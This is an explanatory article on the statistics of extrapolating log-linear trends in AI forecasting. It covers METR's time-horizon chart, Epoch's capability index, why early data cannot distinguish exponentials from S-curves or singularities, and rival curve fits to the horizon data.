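# Critiques of straight-line extrapolation on logarithmic plots in AI forecasting

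## What a straight line on a logarithmic plot claims, and how AI forecasters use it

Many AI forecasts rely on trend extrapolation. A forecaster plots several years of measurements of AI systems on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, finds that the points lie close to a straight line, and extends the line into the future. People disagree about whether the extended line should be the default prediction.

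The most famous of these lines comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its chart shows how long a task each model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, GPT-2, a model from 2019, succeeded half the time at tasks of about two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, did equally well at tasks of about 50 minutes. The models in between fall near a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with task length doubling roughly every seven months. In a 2025 paper, METR extended that line and concluded that, if the results carry over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a human a month within five years.

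The Indian Express reported that Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up, and that AI companies try to outdo one another's scores. The article quoted Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying her team hadn't expected "such a straight line". The bigger worry is that a model that can finish very long programming tasks might build a better model, which would build a better one in turn. Researchers call this hypothetical process an intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement, and much of the argument about the chart is about how near it is.

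### Exponential growth on a logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If y0 is its value at the start and T is its doubling time, then after a time t its value is

y = y0 · 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

log2 y = log2 y0 + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A logarithmic axis spaces values by their logarithms, so the distance from one minute to two minutes is the same as the distance from one hour to two hours. A straight line on such a plot, or log-linear trend, therefore amounts to the claim that the quantity keeps multiplying at a constant rate. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time.

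If y0 is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and T is seven months, the line reaches one working month in the second half of 2029. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 200 times as long as 50 minutes. That increase requires log2(200), or about 7.6, doublings, which take roughly 53 months at seven months each.

By the same arithmetic, the doubling time affects the date more than the starting value does. If the true starting value were 100 minutes instead of 50, the date would move by one doubling, or seven months, but if the doubling time were three and a half months instead of seven, the date would move by more than two years. This is why one of the 2025 paper's main authors, in a note for METR on the limits of the work, cares much more about the slope than about any single model's score. The author says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's figure is half a second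 or three seconds, because the slope comes out much the same. The author names as the most important results the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the year the extended line reaches 167 hours, 2030.

On a straight line of this kind, each doubling adds as much as all the previous growth combined. The last seven months before the line reached 167-hour tasks would add more than 80 hours, whereas the six years up to early 2025 added less than one hour.

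### Compute, benchmark scores and time horizons

AI forecasters draw such lines through three sorts of data. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, but forecasters can estimate it without testing the model. Its causes are also fairly well understood. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, counts compute trends among the forecasting inputs that carry a genuine signal, because they follow from hardware economics.

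Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and the score is usually a percentage, so it can't grow exponentially for long. Models often go from very low scores to nearly perfect ones within a couple of years, and then someone writes a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts gives the example of a forecaster in 2013, who might have extrapolated speech-recognition scores to 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

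The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which boils down results on many benchmarks to one number per model. As Ho, Denain and colleagues explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the method assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%.

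Nobody observes the capabilities or the difficulties directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all the unknowns together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. A weak early model and a strong recent one may share no useful benchmark, but they can still be compared through a chain of models and benchmarks between them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers used one benchmark, WinoGrande, to set both. The published ECI rescales the results to make them easier to read.

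This calculation doesn't use dates, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the best models against their release dates, capability rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. This is the same sort of claim as an exponential trend, though it can look tamer because the graph's vertical axis is linear. The logarithm is already in the index, since by the formula each fixed step in capability multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by a fixed factor.

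The time horizon, METR's measure, takes more building. METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean; where it has no reliable human times, it relies on estimates. Then AI models attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what happens next: for each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human task length. If d is the length of a task, one can write the curve as

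p = σ(β · (log2 h − log2 d))

The fit yields two numbers per model, h and β. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half, and β measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would have a predicted chance of success of about 65% on a 30-minute task and 35% on a two-hour task. Its predicted chance would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

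METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which METR (2026) puts at 196 days for the full series, with a faster pace in recent years. The logistic curve from the earlier step describes how one model performs on short and long tasks, and METR would fit it the same way even if progress stopped. It is unrelated to the S-curves that critics expect to see over time.

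A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The person in the comparison is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew the code. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

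The curve also rests on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and span the same height on the chart.

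The suite has also been running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. According to the article, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

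Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, and also with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Forecasters can therefore convert a straight line in one of these three series into a straight line in another. They often do, and each conversion adds its own error.

### Describing the past, guessing the future, dating an event

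The
 claim that "time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019" describes the past. It can be wrong if the tasks are unrepresentative or the measurements are bad, but it isn't a forecast for 2028. Much of METR's own writing is also descriptive. METR explains on one page that it chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. On the same page, METR explicitly denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can automate all jobs.

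A default forecast goes further and assumes that the line continues, because the forecaster has no detailed theory of what will speed progress up or slow it down. The five-year projection in METR's 2025 paper is of this kind, though it is conditional. The newsletter Understanding AI also started from GPT-5's horizon of around three hours, assumed a doubling every six or seven months, and projected month-long tasks in 2028.

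Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI also use the line this way, and call their extrapolation "naive". It gives a capability score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They convert the 4.4 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They add that the method leaves out whatever drives the trend. Progress would fall below the line if spending on compute slowed, or rise above it if AI systems started to speed up AI research.

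The boldest use of the line is to put a date on a named event, such as the automation of AI research. The forecaster then also has to decide what horizon would suffice for the event, and whether success on test tasks carries over to the real job. The METR author points out that estimating how much faster research goes at a given horizon would take data on how people spend their time when they work with AI, which the chart doesn't contain. Ramez Naam, a critic of these forecasts, challenges this step in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark horizons hugely overstate the tasks that AI completes reliably inside the AI companies.

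An early example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, added up the growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4, extended it to 2027, and argued that artificial general intelligence by then was plausible. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses time horizons, and its model allows for superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks and the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. One argument for this is that an AI that could do everything a human can would have no upper limit on its horizon. But there is little data on how strongly the curve should bend, and the METR author notes that this one setting can move the model's date for an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

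Dates like these became much more alarming in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now expected the intelligence explosion in 2027, and METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought full automation of AI research in 2027 was a serious possibility but less likely than not, and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates dramatically.

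One can accept a straight line as a description of the trend and still reject the dates extrapolated from it. Second Thoughts takes roughly this position. It treats METR's trend as perhaps the first rigorous way to forecast progress on real-world tasks, but complains that readers took it for a prediction of general AI in five years. The RAND report instead concludes that planners should use forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for and should not optimise around a single date. That seems sensible, though planners still have to decide how seriously to take the scenario in which the line continues.

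### The objections and the main reply

Critics of the straight line have five main complaints. Growth may saturate, following an S-curve that looks almost exponential early on but later levels off at a ceiling. The trend may go through a regime change, a lasting shift in its slope or in the process behind it. The slope depends on the start date, so two people can get different doubling times from the same chart. The series are short, with few leading models to fit a curve to. Finally, the logarithmic scale hides noise, since a gap that looks tiny on the plot may be the difference between a four-hour task and an eight-hour one.

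Saturation and regime change are problems only for someone who extends the line. The start date, the short series and the noise also affect how the line describes the past. A forecast of an event is subject to all of these problems. Defenders of the method appeal mainly to its track record, because such lines have often stayed straight after people said they were about to bend.

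## Why early data cannot tell an exponential from an S-curve

No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever, so critics of the straight line often propose an S-curve instead. But an S-curve starts out almost exactly exponential, and someone with data only from that early stretch can't work out from the data whether the ceiling is close, far off or absent. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

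y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, t0 is the time of the inflection point, and k is the growth rate at the very start, when the ceiling has almost no effect.

### How late the bend appears

Differentiating the formula gives the speed of growth:

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Dividing both sides by y shows that the proportional growth rate is k(1 − f), where f = y/L is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. At 10% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 90% of its original rate, and at 50% it grows at half its original rate.

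One can also compare the curve's level with the exponential it started on. Long before t0, the term e^(−k(t − t0)) is so large that the 1 beside it makes no difference, and the curve follows

E = L · e^(k(t − t0))

Dividing the S-curve y by its original exponential E gives 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t0))), which equals 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the ceiling the S-curve has reached. So the S-curve is 10% below the exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches 50%.

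The table works this out for a quantity that doubles every four months at the start.

| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Distance below the exponential | Doublings left | Time to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 1% | 6.6 | 27 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 10% | 3.3 | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 25% | 2 | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | factor of 2 | 1 | none |
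| 90% | 40 months | factor of 10 | 0.15 | 13 months ago |

The times in the last column follow from the ratio f/(1 − f), which equals e^(k(t − t0)) and so doubles every four months along the whole curve. Between 10% and 50% of the ceiling, the ratio rises from 1/9 to 1, which is log2(9), or about 3.2, doublings and takes about 13 months.

Suppose each measurement is accurate only to within a factor of two. The S-curve doesn't fall below the exponential by that much until its midpoint, when the quantity has one doubling left. Anyone who waits for a single point to fall clearly below the line will therefore learn about the ceiling only when growth is nearly over.

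Averaging over many points helps because some of the errors cancel. But the forecaster has to estimate the original exponential's slope from the same points, and a slightly flatter straight line accounts for most of the bend. For example, if two years of perfect measurements end at a quarter of the ceiling, a straight line through the first and last points has a doubling time of 4.3 months and is never more than about 12% away from the true curve. On a logarithmic plot, the data would look like a steady exponential trend, even though the ceiling is only two doublings away.

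### Why the ceiling is the hardest number to estimate

The early exponential can be rewritten as

E = (L · e^(−k·t0)) · e^(kt)

Early data determine k and the product in brackets, but not L and t0 separately. If the ceiling were twice as high and the midpoint came one doubling time later, the early part of the curve would be the same. Statisticians call parameters like L and t0 non-identifiable when the data can't determine them. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) uses the same approximation to show that the maximum size in a logistic growth model is non-identifiable while the size is still far below it.

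Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* that errors in the growth rate k make the estimated ceiling L even less reliable. L equals the bracketed product multiplied by e^(k·t0), so an error in k has an exponential effect on L. If the midpoint lies ten doublings after the start of the data, a 10% error in k changes the ceiling by a factor of two, even with the date of the midpoint held fixed.

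The researchers tested this on COVID-19 case counts from the spring of 2020. They replaced the latest count with a random number whose mean was that count and whose standard deviation was 20% of it, then refitted the logistic curve. They did this 100 times for each country. For the United Kingdom, which was early in its outbreak, the curves spread so widely that they were useless as forecasts. The spread was smaller for Italy, where the epidemic was further along. Changing the first or middle count this way made very little difference.

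A close fit to early data does not make a forecast reliable. Faranda and colleagues also fitted curves to French data from March 2020, varying the first and last days, and every fit had an R² above 0.99. The confidence intervals were about as thin as the plotted lines, yet the forecasts changed a lot depending on which day the data ended.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to artificial logistic data with random noise added, under a variety of conditions. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling was uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. That is a decent forecast, but a quantity halfway up the curve can double only once more before it reaches the ceiling.

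Estimates of an S-curve's ceiling are much less reliable when they use less of the curve. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) revisits simulated fits that used only the first 20% of the curve. Among those, a fit with a 10% lower growth rate could have a ceiling twice as high. Few AI trends have a growth rate known to within 10%.

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, simulated an epidemic with a final size of 20,000 cases, added noise to make 500 versions of it, and fitted a generalised logistic curve to the first 20 days of data, the first 30, and so on up to 90. The final size was the least certain parameter in all the early fits, and its uncertainty dropped sharply only once the data included days after the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the cumulative curve. With the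 noisier data, uncertainty about the final size could even increase for a while as growth began to slow, so the first signs of a bend don't necessarily help much in estimating it.

Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, and he warned that all fitting programs tend to have this bias. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

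Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his co-authors found the same bias when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues 2021, *Sigmoids behaving badly*). The estimated inflection point stayed close to the forecast date until the real inflection arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling likewise drift towards twice the current level, which is where the ceiling would be if the midpoint were today. A forecaster who repeatedly fits an S-curve to a trend that is still exponential will therefore tend to conclude each time that it is about to slow down.

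In another of their experiments, the true ceiling was 1 and the researchers had five noisy points, the last at about 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. These averages make the estimates look better than they were, because the researchers had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. A forecaster who ignored the data and guessed the middle of that range would have been exactly right.

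All of these simulations make the generous assumption that the person fitting the curve knows it has a logistic or very similar shape. If growth is logistic, three perfect measurements determine the whole curve. But Sandberg and colleagues describe S-curves that are purely exponential up to half the ceiling and then slow. For these curves, even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. In their more realistic example, two simulated epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods have indistinguishable case counts for 18 days and then diverge widely.

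### The same data also fit a singularity

It would be odd to conclude from this that one should expect a bend downwards. Early data are just as bad at ruling out a bend upwards. Karami and colleagues use a growth equation that makes this easy to see:

dy/dt = r · y^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential, and if p is less than 1, it is slower. They stop there, but nothing in the algebra does. Set p = 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, and let y0 be the starting value and g the starting growth rate. The solution is

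y = y0 · (1 − ε·g·t)^(−1/ε)

When t reaches 1/(ε·g), the bracket is zero and y is infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes slightly less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the starting doubling time is again four months. Each doubling then takes about 3.4% less time than the last, and y becomes infinite after 115 months, a little under ten years. After the first two years, though, the curve is only 1.7 times as high as the exponential it started on. On a log plot, a straight line through the first and last values of those two years is never more than about 15% away from the curve.

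An exponential, an S-curve with two doublings left before its ceiling, and a curve that becomes infinite in seven and a half years can all look much the same over two years of data. If measurements are accurate only to within a factor of two, no fitting method could reliably tell them apart, so forecasters have to choose based on what they believe about the process.

Infinite compute or money is physically impossible, so an equation that predicts a singularity in either must fail before the predicted date. An infinite time horizon is less absurd, because an AI that could do everything a human can would have no upper limit on its time horizon.

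### Ceilings on a quantity, on its logarithm and on a percentage

People who say AI progress will follow an S-curve may mean different things, depending on what they think has a ceiling. In the logistic curve above, the quantity itself has the ceiling. On a logarithmic plot, that curve is almost straight until the last few doublings and then flattens quickly.

Someone could instead fit the S-curve to the logarithm:

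log2 y = M / (1 + e^(−c(t − t0)))

The ceiling on y is then 2^M. Suppose y is a time horizon in minutes that starts near one minute, and M is 17. The ceiling is about 2,200 hours, slightly more than a working year. Growth on the logarithmic plot is fastest at the midpoint, where log2 y is 8.5 and the horizon is about six hours. The trend then slows, with 8.5 doublings left. An ordinary logistic curve with the same ceiling wouldn't reach its midpoint until the horizon was about 1,100 hours, with one doubling left.

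Before its midpoint, the S-curve in the logarithm bends upwards on the logarithmic plot, so that its growth is superexponential. An upward bend in the data could therefore be the first half of an S-curve. A logistic curve fitted to the ECI, which behaves like a logarithm already, is of this second type, and it makes a much stronger claim about an early slowdown than a logistic curve fitted to raw time horizons. (Several teams have fitted such curves to real AI data, with conflicting results.)

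Percentage scores are a separate matter, because their ceiling comes from the way people mark tests. In the formula behind the ECI, a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)). Suppose the model's capability C rises steadily by g units a year and equals the benchmark's difficulty D at time t0. Then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−αg(t − t0)))

which is exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. At the pace that Ho and colleagues found, 0.55 units a year, and with a steepness α of 4, the score goes from 10% to 90% in two years, after which it crawls. The score would also flatten near 100% if capability were accelerating, only sooner.

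The S-shape of a benchmark's scores over time is not evidence that the underlying ability is levelling off. If capability stopped rising, the score would stop rising too, but it could stop at any level, such as 60%. Near the top of the scale, the same gain in capability raises the score by less. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds of success, so it takes about as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%.

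### "All exponentials become sigmoids"

The saturation argument is usually shortened to the claim that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that this is technically true but objects that the slogan gives no date. A prediction that AI won't reach a certain level requires the ceiling to be below that level, and the slogan would be equally true if the ceiling were a thousand times higher than that level.

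A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *all exponentials are eventually s curves* similarly argues that the bend is useful only to a forecaster with a principled reason for putting the limit in a particular place. Another participant replies that a model with a bend is still arguably better, since everyone knows that the bend will come. This reply has some merit, but it only justifies a wider range of forecasts. If the ceiling were equally likely to fall in any of the next 20 doublings, the chance of its falling in the next three would be 15%. The straight line would still be the best guess for those three doublings, with a real chance that growth would fall short of it.

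For trends whose causes are completely unknown, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things last about as long again as they already have. The essay dates the current AI trend from 2019, which gives it about seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The essay calls that start date fairly arbitrary, and moving it two years earlier would lower the 22% to 18%. Even so, the rule gives a forecast that can be scored later.

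An apparent bend in a curve can be false, so better forecasts need information from outside the graph. According to the blog post *Plots and predictions*, new COVID-19 cases in South Korea fell from about 20 a week to about 3 in February 2020, which looked like success. Then the cumulative total jumped from 30 to 100 and exponential growth resumed.

The most valuable outside information is the ceiling. If the forecaster knows L, then f is known too, and the time left until the midpoint is the doubling time multiplied by log2((1 − f)/f). An approximate ceiling is still useful. In the four-month example, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling reaches the midpoint in 27 months, and doubling the ceiling adds only about four months. But if the ceiling is known only to within a factor of 1,000, the midpoint could fall anywhere in a 40-month range.

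The limiting resource in an epidemic is the people who can still catch the disease. Total infections can't exceed the population P, and in a simple model new infections start to decline once P(1 − 1/R0) people have had the disease, where R0 is the number of people each patient infects at first. That is half the population if R0 is 2 and two thirds if R0 is 3. Sandberg and colleagues caution that early estimates of R0 are poor, but even a bad estimate narrows down this turning point far more than the case curve does. Modis likewise wants a forecaster to identify something that multiplies and a limited resource it competes for before fitting an S-curve, though he also accepts a good fit to a large section of the curve.

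AI forecasters have part of this information. Astral Codex Ten notes that they know how data centres work and what they cost, but can't say how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why scaling laws hold. A firm limit on spending or electricity would cap training compute and let forecasters estimate roughly when the bend will come. It wouldn't cap capability, because better algorithms can also get more out of the same compute.

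## Rival curves fitted to the time-horizon data

Researchers and bloggers have fitted many other curves to METR's time horizons, including S-curves that level off within a year and hyperbolas that reach infinity in 2026. The best-known S-curve comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a February preprint from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. METR had tried an S-curve in 2025, found its inflection point far in the future, and ruled out a plateau any time soon. Ge and colleagues fitted one to newer data and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

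### An S-curve with its midpoint in the past

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They took METR's horizon for each model as given and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling, while δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and the date of the midpoint. The fit uses the values of γ, δ1 and δ2 that minimise the average squared gap between the curve and the horizons, measured in minutes. METR's exponential fit minimises the gaps in logarithms instead, and has an R² of 0.98.

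A curve alone is a weak reason to expect a plateau, so Ge and colleagues add a story about its cause. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ge and colleagues suspect that the older sources of progress, mainly bigger models and more data, were fading by then and that reasoning took over. Their second model multiplies the two:

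h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

Base ability is b, and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason. If both are sigmoids, base ability has its midpoint on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and reasoning has its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. In this model, progress picks up again only if somebody makes another breakthrough as big as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say that only people who know the field can judge how likely that is. (They also prove a theorem about how long a product of many staggered sigmoids keeps growing.)

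They tried replacing the two sigmoids with exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials). The table gives their mean squared errors and the square root of each, which is a rough typical error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | What the fit optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes | Squared error in minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes | Likelihood of the task results |
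| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
| Two-part model with splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes | Likelihood of the task results |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes | Likelihood of the task results |

The single sigmoid has by far the best score in the table, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to do well on this measure, and they admit that this makes the comparison unfair. They also point out that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's line, and that they scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

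The last row is a good reason to distrust the ranking. A two-part model with exponentials can match a single exponential almost exactly if γ2 is set close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times METR's. The shape of the curve can't explain that difference, so it must come largely from what each fit optimised.

Ge and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about how much they claim. In their abstract, they say that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term. Elsewhere they call continued exponential growth plausible and say they only want to show how fragile the forecasts are. Their evidence is good enough to show that the forecasts are fragile, but not to support the claim in the abstract.

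### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, which had a horizon of 137 minutes. The errors are 0.8 minutes and 27 minutes. A least-squares fit in minutes squares these to 0.64 and about 750, so the miss on GPT-5 counts more than a thousand times as much. On a logarithmic scale the two misses are the same size. A fit in minutes is therefore mostly a fit to the five models from 2025, whereas METR's logarithmic fit gives the doubling from two seconds to four seconds as much weight as the doubling from one hour to two.

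Reconstructing the sigmoid shows how little the early models matter. Ge and colleagues don't give its ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, which here is 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for the models on either side of that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes at the midpoint, so the ceiling is about 3 hours 25 minutes.

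A logistic curve with this midpoint and ceiling that also goes through GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds instead of four minutes, and GPT-2's at about a fifth of a millisecond instead of two seconds. These misses have little effect on a fit in minutes, where GPT-4's adds about 13 to a total squared error of roughly 410 and GPT-2's adds almost nothing. In logarithms, though, the curve's value for GPT-2 is too low by 13 doublings. A sigmoid that has to match GPT-2 as well as GPT-5 must grow much more slowly, so its midpoint comes later. If METR fitted its own sigmoid in logarithms, as it did its straight line, this is probably a large part of why the two teams disagreed.

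Least squares works best when all the measurements have errors of about the same size. METR (2026) says that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so they are similar in logarithms but very different in minutes. This favours METR's method of fitting the logarithms. Someone who only wants to forecast the next year might have good reason to give recent models more weight, but they should then weight the exponential the same way, and the table has no single exponential fitted in minutes.

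### A singularity that came from a fitting error

The same mismatch had already misled someone in the opposite direction. In 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 published *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. The post fits the curve

h = A / (tc − t)^q

which becomes infinite at the date tc. This is the finite-time singularity from the previous section, with q equal to 1/ε. Valentin2026 borrowed the idea from condensed matter physics, where some quantities diverge in this way near a critical point.

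The singularity falls on 6 November 2025 if q is 1, 6 May 2026 if q is 2, and 15 November 2026 if q is 3. Higher values fitted even better and gave later dates, up to December 2027 for a q of 5. Valentin2026 ruled out these higher values on grounds other than fit, arguing that an AI that can do month-long tasks should be able to do nearly anything, so the curve should go from one month to infinity within a few months. That already takes more than three and a half months if q is 3, and about a year if q is 5. Valentin2026 also stressed that an infinite horizon would mean only that AI could do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can do, which might not include breakthrough research.

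In Valentin2026's fits, even the plain hyperbola (q = 1) had a third of the exponential's squared error. But another user, gjm, read the code and found that Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared errors on the horizons. When gjm fitted both to the horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.141. The exponential also fitted better when gjm fitted both to the logarithms. Valentin2026 agreed and put a correction at the top of the post.

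The corrected exponential has a doubling time of about four and a half months, instead of the seven that METR got from fitting the logarithms. So the choice of error measure can change the slope of a forecast a great deal, even when both fits are exponential.

All three singularity dates had passed when METR published its update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

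### What the next models did to the S-curve

Before the preprint's date, METR had already published an estimate above the sigmoid's ceiling of about 3 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task suite, which Ge and colleagues also used. Their data end with the model just before it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon when she made her forecasts in mid-January, almost four weeks before the date on the preprint.

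The Opus 4.5 result alone isn't conclusive, because the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. METR (2026) also found in March that a setting in its fitting software had inflated the horizons of strong models by up to 20%. Reducing the Opus 4.5 estimate by 20% would still leave it at 3 hours 51 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours on a newer suite, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours on the newer suite, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on the old one. Raising the curve's ceiling in proportion, to adjust for the change of suite, puts it at about four and a half hours, which is still below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Lee quotes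 a METR researcher's warning that these measurements are extremely noisy, but the noise would have to be worse than METR thinks for this sigmoid to fit.

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the Wharton curve first in a list of S-curves that people had predicted too early. He showed a plot with the next model far above the curve. The simulations in the previous section suggest that the error was more than bad luck, because logistic fits to a trend that is still exponential tend to put the midpoint close to the present. Ge and colleagues' midpoint was less than six months before their last data point.

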